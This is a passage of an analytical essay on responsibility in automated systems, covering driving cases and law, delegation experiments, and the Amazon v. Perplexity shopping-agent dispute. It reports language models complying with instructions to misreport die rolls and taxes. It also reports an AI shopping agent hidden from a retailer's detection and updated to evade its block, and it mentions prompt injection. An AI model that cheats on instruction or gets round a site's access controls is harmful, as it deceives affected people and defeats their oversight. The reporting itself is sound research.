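She also had enough time to act. Suppose an attentive driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 0.92 g, the hardest the police thought the car could brake on that road. At 45 mph, the car travels about 99 feet before the driver brakes and another 74 feet while it stops. To stop in time, the driver would need to notice Herzberg about 2.6 seconds before impact, and the view was clear for at least 5.6 seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

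Automation complacency is a partial defence. The investigators called prolonged distraction one of its typical effects, and people generally find it hard to stay alert while watching a machine that almost never needs them. But the stream began a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so monotony on that trip cannot explain all of the distraction. A safety driver in a car that cannot yet be trusted to drive alone is also in a different position from the user of an approved self-driving car, whom some laws protect from prosecution.

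It seems fair to blame Vasquez for failing to watch the road, because that was her duty and she could have done it. Treating her as the only person at fault for Herzberg's death is much harder to justify. Uber relied on one person's attention as its main protection against a known weakness in its software, even though it had evidence that some of its drivers did not pay attention.

This would be a clearer case of blame without matching power if Vasquez had been watching the road with her hands ready and the car had swerved at a pedestrian half a second before impact. She would have had formal authority to steer away but no time to use it. Convicting her for the death would punish her for something she could not have prevented.

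### Measuring causal responsibility

Some engineers have tried to replace such judgements with a number. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) measure how much of a system's behaviour comes from the human rather than the machine. They distinguish this causal responsibility from role responsibility, the duties an operator has to answer for.

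Their measure uses *entropy*, which expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain to happen has an entropy of 0. If the human always has the final word, the formula is:

Responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

X is the human's action and Y is the machine's output. H(X) is the total uncertainty about what the human will do, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the machine's output is known. The human scores 0 if she always does what the machine recommends, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if her actions are unrelated to its recommendations.

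Suppose an operator approves half of all cases and refuses the other half, so H(X) is 1 bit. She follows the machine 95% of the time, whether it recommends approval or refusal. The uncertainty that remains is:

H(X|Y) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 ≈ 0.29

Dividing by 1 gives her a score of about 0.29. If she followed the machine 99% of the time, she would score about 0.08.

Douer and Meyer applied the model to a hypothetical weapon that identifies targets and lets an operator decide whether to fire. They assumed that the operator was rational, knew how accurate the machine was and had the same priorities as its designers. When the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, her responsibility fell below 20%. This was true whether she had to approve each attack or could only stop it. They conclude that requiring a human "in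 the loop" does not guarantee that the human has much influence.

The score is an average over many cases, so it cannot show who caused a particular accident. It also does not account for time pressure or the stakes of each decision. Suppose a car encounters 1,000 possible hazards. The software brakes for 100 of them, and the driver brakes for ten more that the software missed. She scores only about 0.16, even if she saved a life each of those ten times.

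The measure also does not distinguish good judgement from bad. An operator who ignores the machine and tosses a coin scores 1. One who always does the opposite of what it recommends scores 0, because anyone who knows the recommendation can predict her action perfectly. An operator who studies every case and happens to agree with the machine each time also scores 0.

This last problem arises in the Tempe case. Vasquez did not intervene during the final 19 minutes until just before impact, so she would score close to 0 for that period. A driver who had watched the road carefully and found no reason to intervene would have had the same score. A low score is a good defence only if the operator had little power, but it may also mean that she had power and neglected to use it.

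Douer and Meyer contrast their ResQu model with one that looks back at a single event. The second model gives each participant a score of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that participant's choice made a difference to the outcome. If Vasquez could have prevented the crash by watching the road, N is 0 and she scores 1, which means full responsibility. Uber also scores 1 if Volvo's simulation is right that leaving the factory brake on would have prevented the crash. ResQu, by contrast, assigns Vasquez almost no responsibility. How much blame she deserves also depends on her duties and on what she could reasonably have known.

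### A jury that divided the fault

Unlike scores of this kind, the shares of fault a jury assigns for an accident must add up to 100%. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Miami jury divided fault between a distracted driver and Tesla, which made his car.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which helps with steering and speed but requires the driver to supervise. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died and he was severely injured, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

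In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The $42.6 million in compensation was Tesla's third of about $129 million. Tesla alone was liable for the punitive damages, so it owed far more than its share of the fault would suggest.

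McGee and Vasquez were both looking away from the road while software controlled the car, but the legal results were very different, partly because one case was civil and the other criminal. A criminal court decides whether each defendant is guilty, so it could not split guilt by percentage between Vasquez and Uber, which prosecutors never charged. A civil jury can assign most of the fault to the driver and still make the manufacturer pay damages. No civil jury divided fault for the Tempe crash, because Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter.

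The comparison is limited because McGee was a customer driving his own car, while Vasquez was an employee testing an unfinished system under her employer's rules. Uber had more control over her working conditions than Tesla had over McGee's behaviour, so a jury might well have assigned Uber more than 33% of the fault.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, filed a brief supporting Tesla on 9 July, and its *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) then listed the appeal as pending. The Chamber argues that the verdict would impose a duty on carmakers to adopt features that are not industry standard.

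The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also support Tesla, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. They want the court to enter judgment for the company or order a new trial or, failing both, to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would help Tesla only if the court excludes McGee's share of the compensation from the calculation. Three times Tesla's $42.6 million share is about $128 million, but three times the full $129 million is more than the jury awarded.

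## Experiments on delegation, deference and blame

The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver, but nobody can tell from the verdict whether his share would have been smaller if the car had been more autonomous. Experimenters can come closer to answering such questions by describing similar crashes to different groups, or giving them the same task, and changing one feature, such as who was driving or whether participants will have to explain themselves afterwards. Most of these experiments use invented crashes, simulated cockpits or games played for a few cents, so they are better at detecting a relationship than at measuring how strong it would be in a bank or a courtroom.

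### Reporting a die roll through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. In their first study, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

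A control group reported the rolls themselves. Everyone else had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

| Method | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Rules | Told the program what to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| Examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports to train the program: honest, sometimes inflated or always six | About 50% |
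| Goal | Set a seven-position dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study, with 801 people, participants in the delegation groups could choose to report the rolls themselves. About half delegated, regardless of the kind of instruction they would have to give. Their honesty rates were very similar to those in the first study.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how morally uncomfortable it is to cheat. Someone who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the program and tell herself that she never asked it to lie. The explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from behaviour, because questions about participants' moral emotions produced no clear pattern. It also doesn't explain why honesty was about 20 points lower with rules than without delegation,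 even though rules require people to state the lie exactly. The researchers had not expected this difference.

The 15% figure also needs some caution, because only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, and random settings would have produced about 14% honesty. Participants had seen an explanation of the dial and had money at stake, so they probably did not choose at random. But each method offered a different number of ways to be dishonest, which may account for part of the difference in honesty between methods.

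The program had very little discretion, even when the participant gave it a goal instead of rules that fixed every report in advance. The dial set a target total between 35 and 60, and the program changed randomly chosen reports until they added up to it. Whichever method she used, the participant kept the formal authority to choose honesty or dishonesty, and the program ran equally unattended. The important difference between the methods was how much of the lie she had to put into words. Classifying all three as "high autonomy" would have hidden that difference.

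### Giving people and software the same dishonest instructions

In the next experiment, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. The writers classified about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, and there was no evidence that they asked for more cheating from machines than from humans. Another 975 people then acted as the human agents, while language models acted as the machine agents.

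Human and machine agents both overwhelmingly obeyed instructions to report honestly. When told to cheat fully by reporting a six every time, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in 98% of cases and Llama 3.3 in 79%, but many human agents reported honestly, even though refusing cost them money. The difference remained when people received the instructions written for machines and vice versa, so the wording did not explain it.

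A further experiment used a tax return instead of dice. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income, which was subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. This time they asked for slightly more cheating from machines than from human agents, intending machines to declare 82.9% of income on average and human agents 85.0%. Across the two tasks, human agents followed about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, while machines followed about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the dice task.

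These differences affect how much power a dishonest manager has. Suppose 100 managers each order a subordinate to falsify a report, and 40 subordinates obey. If the managers give the same order to software that carries it out 95% of the time, there are 95 false reports instead of 40. The managers are no more dishonest and have the same formal authority, but their effective authority has grown because more of their orders are carried out.

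Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity had little effect on the three newer models. Only an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions, stopped them from complying most of the time. Such a ban is hard to use widely, because somebody has to anticipate each form of cheating. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so the compliance rates may not apply to current agents.

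Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found this in a game where a group risks a loss unless its members contribute enough to prevent it. The paper also describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people sharing out money tended to choose human agents who would give the least away. People therefore use human intermediaries, as well as machines, to avoid doing something unpleasant themselves.

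### Blame when a driver and software share a car

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), participants read about a car that kills a pedestrian. In the main comparisons, the car has a main driver, who operates it, and a backup, who watches and can override the driver. Either can be a person or software. In one version, the main driver is on course to avoid the pedestrian, but the backup swerves into her. In the other, the main driver heads towards her and the backup fails to step in, much as happened in Tempe.

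Participants rated how much each driver was to blame for the death and how much each had caused it. Awad and colleagues combined the two ratings because they did not differ significantly, so the combined score cannot show whether people separate causal responsibility from blame. The software's score also averages ratings of the car and of the company behind it.

When only the backup made a mistake, its score did not depend significantly on whether it was human. In the first experiment, with 786 participants, a backup that swerved into the pedestrian scored about 86 if human and 82 if software, according to the regression estimates. A main driver who had done nothing wrong scored about 20. The null result is informative because earlier research had suggested that people may blame robots more than humans for the same decision.

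When the human driver and the software both failed to avoid the pedestrian, people blamed the software less. The scores below come from the second experiment. The human scores are calculated from its regression estimates, which cover 382 people who read about shared-control cars.

| Main driver | Backup | Human's score | Software's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Software | 72.8 | 48.5 |
| Software | Human | 70.2 | 59.5 |
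| Software | None | No human driver | 75.6 |

For comparison, the first experiment included a car in which software filled both roles. Software that drove at the pedestrian scored 68.0 with a software backup and 57.2 with a human one, although it had made the same mistake. Participants rated people and software as equally competent, so they were not excusing the software as less able.

The reduction did not appear in a third experiment, with 586 participants, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. People blamed human and software drivers about equally. The main result resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, but a lower score for the software does not by itself show that the human received more blame as a result, because the scores did not have to add up to a fixed total.

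Awad and colleagues think the finding extends to real crashes. They point to the press coverage of a fatal Tesla Autopilot crash in 2016, which focused on an unfounded rumour that the driver had been watching a film. In *Benavides*, the jury assigned the driver twice as much fault as Tesla, which is consistent with the experiments. But it also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which is hard to describe as an under-reaction to the software's failure.

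### Following an unreliable aid

A monitoring system can gain effective authority over the person who is supposed to check it. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes a test of this with 80 students on a simulated flight task. Each had to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments were always right.

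The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. Skitka calls these misses omission errors. On six other occasions the aid made a recommendation that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. These were commission errors, and almost a quarter of the students made all six.

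When the aid was wrong, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, although they had the formal authority to ignore it and accurate instruments in front of them. They did this even though they underestimated its accuracy, which they put at about 82% when it was actually 94%. The aid still helped on balance, because students with it responded correctly to 88.7 events out of 100 and those without it to 83.7. An employer who looked only at overall accuracy would install it and might never notice the new errors.

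Trust may play a larger part in driving. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* reports that people who trusted a self-driving system more were less likely to stay aware enough to take back control. Respondents generally said they accepted responsibility when operating such a car, but this evidently did not ensure that they stayed attentive.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for the same deference in public administration and did not find it. They gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some participants were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. The algorithm's prediction was no more persuasive than the expert's. They found the same result in a second experiment, which also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants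 were more inclined to follow advice that predicted poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and this tendency did not differ significantly between algorithm and expert. In work published in 2023, they repeated the design with Dutch civil servants and again found no special deference to the algorithm, but the ethnic pattern did not recur.

These results are compatible with Skitka's. Her students were busy with several tasks at once, and she compared having an aid with having none. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared two advisers, so their null result shows only that people did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert, not how much they deferred to either. In the second experiment, the same kind of advice carried more weight against some teachers than against others, depending on their ethnicity, which is a further reason not to treat a program's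 effective authority as fixed.

### Whether being answerable makes people check

People can feel less responsible for a task when they share it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, says it occurs with automatic systems as well as with co-workers. If diffusion is part of why people miss a machine's errors, telling them they will have to justify their decisions should help them catch more.

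There is some evidence that accountability reduces errors in work with automation. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published studies on the subject, one of them by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), and cites both as evidence that accountability reduced omission and commission errors. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* gave 52 students a simulated combat task, identifying targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those whom the experimenters held accountable. If the four groups were equal in size, each had only 13 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference that remained.

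Professional pilots responded differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of aircraft with electronic displays through simulated flights and varied whether the pilots were accountable, which had no significant effect on performance. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), which covers both students and pilots, reports that in an analysis done after the experiment, pilots who felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors.

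The second result is much weaker evidence that accountability changes behaviour, because a conscientious pilot may feel answerable and also check her instruments without one causing the other. The null result may have occurred because pilots already answer to airlines and regulators for their flying, so an experimenter's extra demand added little. Students in a laboratory start with almost no accountability, which leaves more room for an effect.

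Wilkins ran a smaller experiment with no authority figure present. He had 40 people play a simulation game with an automated partner, telling half that he would interview them afterwards and the other half that he was not collecting data. Three of his 11 measures differed significantly between the groups: the resources players shared, their own score and the partner's score. His measure of accountability, how prepared players felt to justify their decisions, did not differ significantly, so it is unclear whether accountability caused the differences. Players who believed nobody was recording the game may have taken it less seriously.

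Timing probably also matters. Wilkins cites a review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability worked best when people learned of it before deciding and did not know their audience's views. The loan officer with 1,000 files a day knows in advance that a regulator may question her, but that gives her no extra time for each file. Accountability can make someone want to check, but the students who benefited from it also had time to do so.

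### Whether blame follows autonomy or authority

The car experiments allow a rough test of whether blame depends on who operates the car or on who can override the operator. If it depended on operating the car, a human should score much lower as a backup than as the main driver. If it depended on the power to override, which only the backup has, she should score higher as a backup. Her score fell by about 2.5 points out of more than 70. Perhaps neither factor matters much for human drivers, or perhaps both do and their effects nearly cancel. Awad and colleagues changed the two together, so their results cannot distinguish these possibilities. Adding a backup who could sound a warning but not take control would help separate the two factors.

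In the second experiment, software received 11 points more blame as the main driver than as the backup, but its role made no significant difference in the first. Whether anyone else had erred and whether a human was present had clearer effects on blame than autonomy or authority did.

Authority and accountability also seem unlikely to be strictly independent in practice. If accountability makes students follow a faulty aid less often, it reduces the aid's effective authority in that setting. The null result among pilots suggests that the relationship may be weak or absent in people who already have to answer for their work.

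These findings don't settle who ought to bear the blame. Participants blamed software less for the same mistake when its backup was human. One could defend this by arguing that a manufacturer may reasonably rely on a human backup. That argument depends on facts and principles that the blame scores don't capture, such as how often backups stop paying attention and whether the company knows this happens, as Uber did.

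The scores are still useful for predicting what juries will do. Awad and colleagues fear that jurors will blame software too little in shared-control crashes and leave manufacturers with too little reason to fix it, so they suggest that federal safety rules may be necessary. Their suggestion makes sense only if most people can be wrong about how much blame to assign, because otherwise a jury that followed public opinion could never blame software too little.

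## The UK Automated Vehicles Act: assigning the three by statute

After a crash, a jury has to decide who was in charge of the car and how much blame each party deserves. The British Parliament tried to settle most of these questions in advance with the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which applies mainly in England, Wales and Scotland. The Act deals separately with whether a car can drive itself, whether it is allowed to, and who is responsible for how it drives. According to *Legal background* (2024), part of the Act's official notes, the Act largely follows recommendations from the Law Commissions, which review the law in England and Wales and in Scotland.

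### Capable, authorised and answerable

Section 1 sets out a *self-driving test*. A vehicle passes if it is designed to travel autonomously using one of its features and can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously when its equipment controls its motion and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". The test treats process autonomy as having a single cut-off instead of ten levels. A test car with a safety driver, like Uber's in Tempe, falls below the cut-off while the driver is watching the road and ready to intervene. The test applies to particular places and conditions, so a car might pass on motorways and fail in villages.

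Section 3 lets the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, authorise a vehicle that passes the self-driving test. Under section 4, the authorisation must state how a person switches the self-driving feature on and off, and where and when the vehicle meets the test. It must also classify the feature as "user-in-charge", which needs someone in the vehicle who can take over, or "no-user-in-charge", which does not. The minister does not have to authorise every vehicle that passes, and can suspend or withdraw an authorisation if the vehicle breaks a traffic law.

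If the minister suspends a model's authorisation because several of the cars have run red lights, the software remains as capable as before, but anyone using it is immediately answerable again as an ordinary driver. Section 51 makes an exception for a person who could not reasonably have known about the suspension. The user's insurer would apparently still have to pay for a crash, because insurance is not among the purposes for which a suspension counts under section 9.

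The Act deliberately makes no distinction between capability and authority in advertising. Section 79 makes it an offence for a business to confuse road users about whether an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, and a court must assume that an unauthorised vehicle cannot. A carmaker therefore could not defend an advertisement by proving that its unauthorised car can do so.

Every authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, usually a company, which is responsible under section 6 for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test. Under section 12, a licensed operator detects and responds to problems on journeys where nobody has to be ready to take over. *Welcoming the Automated Vehicles Act* (2024), a briefing from the road-safety body PACTS, describes the operator as overseeing the non-driving parts of the journey.

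On other journeys there is a *user-in-charge*, a person who is in the car and in a position to control it but is not doing so. The Act's second part, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), protects her from prosecution for the way the car drives. It treats her as the driver for other purposes, so she can still commit an offence by being drunk or unlicensed.

The Act defines autonomy, authority and accountability separately, but authority depends on autonomy, and accountability depends on authority. A car that fails the self-driving test cannot be authorised, which matches the rule in automated driving research that authority should not exceed ability. A person in an unauthorised car has no immunity, so what she is accountable for depends on the authority the state has given the car.

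### A speeding car and an unanswered demand

Suppose a woman switches on an authorised user-in-charge feature on a motorway and starts reading a novel. The car drives at 58 mph through a temporary 50 mph limit. Later it issues a *transition demand*, an instruction to take control within a set period. She keeps reading, and the car collides with a van.

| Stage | Who controls the car | Who faces prosecution or penalties | Who pays for damage |
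|---|---|---|---|
| She switches the feature on | The software | The woman, but only for matters other than the driving | The insurer, if the car causes an accident |
| The car speeds | The software | The company, through civil penalties | The company, if the minister orders it to compensate road users |
| The car issues the demand | The software, until she takes over | The company, if the car breaks traffic law | The insurer |
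| The period ends without a response | The software, if the feature is still on | The woman, as a driver, and the company if the car does not deal safely with her silence | The insurer |
| The car hits the van | The software, if the feature is still on | The woman or the company, depending on why the collision happened | The insurer, which may then recover the money from others |

When the car speeds, it commits a "traffic infraction" and the woman commits no offence. Section 44 defines a traffic infraction as anything that would be an offence, or lead to a penalty charge, if a person were in control. Under sections 34 to 36, the minister can order the company to prevent similar infractions, compensate road users or pay a penalty. These sanctions are civil, so nobody is convicted of speeding.

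She keeps her immunity throughout the transition period. Suppose the period is ten seconds, she takes the wheel after two, and the car hits the van a second later. Section 47 still protects her if the collision results from what the car did before she took over, unless her driving after that fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver. This largely protects a driver who has formal authority to steer away but no time to do it.

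If she ignores the demand, section 48 removes her immunity when the period ends, even though the software may still be driving. Under section 49, the law then applies to her as it would to a driver who behaved as she did, but it does not attribute the car's movements to her, so prosecutors would probably have to base a charge such as careless driving on her failure to take over.

Under the Act, the minister must require, as far as reasonably practicable, that cars deal safely with unanswered demands. As an exception, the woman keeps her immunity if the alleged offence results from a breach of that requirement. Suppose the car's authorisation requires it to slow down and stop with its hazard lights on. If it continues at 58 mph into the van, the company faces sanctions, not the woman. If it stops as required and the van then hits it, prosecutors could argue that she caused the collision by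 not taking over. She therefore risks prosecution mostly for collisions that happen even though the car did what it was supposed to do.

The van driver doesn't have to prove that the woman or the company was at fault to be compensated. Under section 2 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the insurer is liable when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. Under the 2024 Act, a vehicle is "driving itself" while an authorised feature is engaged, so the insurer remains liable under this rule after an ignored demand unless the feature has switched off. The rule also covers the woman's own injuries, although her policy can exclude them if they result directly from her failure to install an update she should have known was critical to safety.

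Suppose the van driver's injuries are worth £80,000 and he was a quarter to blame. The insurer pays him £60,000 without making him wait for the companies to settle whose fault it was. It can then recover money from anyone else who is liable to him, such as the manufacturer of a faulty sensor. Parliament has deliberately made the insurer liable even though it had no authority over how the car drove.

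### Taking control without asking

The handover is the most fragile part of this arrangement, because responsibility can return to a person who has not taken control. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, analyse the opposite transfer, in which a machine takes control from a person. They consider a driver who has not braked although the car in front has suddenly slowed. A computer that notices can either warn her or brake by itself:

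P(warning prevents accident) = P(danger detected) × P(inaction detected) × P(driver responds)

P(braking prevents accident) = P(danger detected) × P(inaction detected)

Suppose the computer detects 95% of dangers and 99% of failures to brake, and drivers respond in time to 80% of warnings. Warnings then prevent about 75% of these accidents and automatic braking about 94%. Automatic braking prevents more of them even when the computer makes mistakes, because a warning depends on the same two detections and also on the driver. The formulas assume that the two kinds of detection fail independently and that braking always works once the computer triggers it.

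Automatic braking can prevent accidents, but the computer may also brake when nothing is wrong. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that false warnings and false braking are equally likely in their model, but that needless emergency braking could get the car hit from behind. Suppose the driver isn't braking on a million occasions, 100 of them dangerous, and the computer mistakes one safe occasion in 10,000 for a dangerous one. Automatic braking prevents about 19 more accidents than warnings do, but it also brakes needlessly about 99 times. If more than about one in five of those false alarms led to an accident as serious as the ones prevented, automatic braking would do more harm than good.

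Inagaki and Sheridan describe simulator experiments in which drivers readily accepted automatic braking but were less willing to accept a system that stopped them from changing lanes, even though that system prevented more accidents than warnings did. They suggest that people more easily accept a machine that does what they failed to do than one that stops them from doing what they want. A compromise is to stiffen the steering but let the driver override the system by turning the wheel harder.

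Like a warning, a transition demand works only if the person responds. Suppose 80% of users take over in time. If the car gave up control when the transition period ended, nobody would be in control after one demand in five. If it can instead stop safely in 95% of those cases, only 1% of demands end with neither a driver nor a safe stop. The duty to deal safely with a user's failure to respond may therefore do more for safety than the threat of prosecuting the user.

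Inagaki and Sheridan also doubt that it is wise to blame an operator just because she had full authority, if she had almost no time to use it. The same reasoning would apply if a car made an emergency stop and did not respond to its user's steering. The user would have neither formal nor effective authority over the stop, so prosecuting her for a collision during the stop would be hard to justify, even if she had missed the transition demand.

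### What a distracted person can be expected to do

Someone absorbed in a novel may need time to understand the traffic around her as well as to grip the wheel. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, gives a reason to expect more trouble from self-driving features than from emergency brakes. Drivers gain little by relying on an emergency brake, because it operates for only a few seconds, too briefly for them to do anything else. Cruise control that adjusts the car's speed to traffic does free their attention. They also see it work often enough to learn how it behaves, whereas they rarely see the emergency brake work. A self-driving feature could free a user's attention for hours, yet she might rarely see a transition demand, so she would have a strong reason to stop paying attention and little practice at starting again.

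The Act sets conditions on the car's demand that the user-in-charge take control. Under section 7, the minister must require that anyone who may legally be a user-in-charge can perceive the demand, with particular regard to disabled people. The user must have enough time to prepare and take control, the car must keep driving safely until that period ends, and a further alert must mark its end. The minister has to secure all this only so far as reasonably practicable, and the Act sets no minimum length for the period.

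Users also need to know what the car may require of them. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, each authorisation is expected to make the feature's limits and the transition demand clear to users. But few people are likely to read a government register before a journey, so the dashboard and the manual will probably matter more.

These conditions help the woman only if she can show what happened. To claim immunity, she must normally prove that she was the user-in-charge and that no valid demand had expired. If she argues instead that the car did not respond safely when she failed to react, she needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and prosecutors must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. In either case, the best evidence is probably in the car's logs, which the company may control. Section 14 allows regulations requiring companies to share data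 with public authorities and private businesses such as insurers, but it does not mention users.

### Company data and personal penalties

The minister depends on company data too. A self-driving company knows far more than the government about how its cars behave, and it has an interest in keeping its authorisation. The Ombudsman's investigation of Robodebt similarly relied on information from the department that ran the scheme, and a senior official misled the investigation.

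The Act allows the minister to demand documents and interviews (sections 17 and 18) and allows searches under a warrant (section 28). Section 24 makes it an offence to give false safety information or withhold information the company must provide, with up to five years in prison for individuals. Under section 25, the maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk and an incident of that kind kills or seriously injures someone. The government can also learn of incidents from police reports and its own inspectors, so it does not have to rely on companies alone.

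These powers work better against a company that lies than against one that doesn't have the information. If regulations don't require a company to measure how often users miss its demands, and it never does, it has no figures to withhold. The minister therefore has to know which questions to ask before an accident shows that they matter.

The Act makes some individuals liable for offences about information. This partly answers the further objection that a manager may fear prison more than a fine on her employer. Section 26 also makes the person a company has nominated to be responsible for safety information guilty of the company's offence, unless she took all reasonable precautions. Section 27 covers senior managers who consent to the offence or connive in it.

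This liability does not cover the driving itself. A manager who approves software that follows other cars too closely, and accurately reports this to the minister, commits no offence under these sections. If someone died, her employer could still be prosecuted for a general offence such as corporate manslaughter. In their 2022 report, the Law Commissions favoured regulatory sanctions over prosecutions for bad driving by software, because they wanted a no-blame safety culture in which companies learn from mistakes. The Act's inspectors have the same purpose, since they investigate the causes of incidents but may not determine blame.

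How far the sanctions deter companies will depend partly on regulations, which set the maximum penalty and may link it to turnover. Suspending an authorisation could be a greater threat than a fine, because it can affect every car of a given type. A minister might hesitate to suspend an authorisation because one car ran a red light, but could instead impose a smaller penalty or order corrections.

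### Notices to manufacturers in California

California has a narrower solution for traffic offences by driverless cars. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a driverless Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because there was no driver to receive it. Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, has let officers send a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer since July 2026. The manufacturer must forward the notice, normally within 72 hours, to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the company's permit and can restrict it. The law sets no fine for the notice.

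California and Britain both direct enforcement at a company instead of a passenger. In California, enforcement begins when an officer sees an offence, so it does not depend on the company detecting it, but the regulator still relies on the company to forward the notice. Under the British Act, the minister decides on sanctions and can order compensation or a change to the cars as well as a penalty. The Act also allows regulations requiring police to report incidents to the minister, who would then not have to rely on the company to report them.

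### Waiting for the safety principles

When the Act became law in May 2024, Van Fleet World's *Self-driving vehicles to be on British roads by 2026* reported that self-driving vehicles could be in use within two years. But section 2 bars the minister from authorising any vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

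The government opened a consultation on a draft statement of safety principles on 17 June 2026 and plans to put the statement before Parliament in 2027 (*New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). The draft contained ten principles, and the consultation was due to run until 9 September (Bourne, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, 2026). The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*).

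The insurance rule in section 2 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* has been in force since 21 April 2021. As of late 2026, however, no car is authorised under the 2024 Act, so nobody can yet be a user-in-charge and no court has had to decide whether a transition demand gave someone enough time.

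## Amazon v. Perplexity: who can authorise a shopping agent

The British Act lets one minister decide whether a car may drive itself. Nobody has a similar power over shopping agents, which work in an account that belongs to a customer but sits on a retailer's servers. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, customers had agreed to let Perplexity's agent into their Amazon accounts, but Amazon had not. In March 2026 a federal court in California thought Perplexity was probably breaking the law. Five months later an appeals court disagreed, because it thought the customers were the ones using Amazon's computers.

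### How the Assistant shops

Perplexity, an American AI company, made its web browser, Comet, broadly available in October 2025. The browser contains an AI agent called the Assistant. Suppose a shopper logged in to Amazon asks the Assistant to buy AA batteries for less than $15. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the Assistant takes a screenshot of the page on her computer and sends it to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back an instruction, such as to click on a particular product, and her browser carries it out. This repeats until the task is finished.

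Perplexity says in its appeal brief that its servers never connect directly to Amazon's and that all the traffic passes through the user's computer, according to PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*. The agent uses the same links and buttons the user would, so it can work on a site whether or not the site's owner wants it there, as Educated Guesswork points out.

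In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of deliberately hiding the agent from Amazon's detection systems and so making security risks harder to manage. It cited reports that Comet was vulnerable to *prompt injection*, an attack in which someone plants text that an AI agent mistakes for an instruction. Amazon had already tried to block the agent, and Perplexity had released a software update to get around the block, according to IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*. Amazon sued in November.

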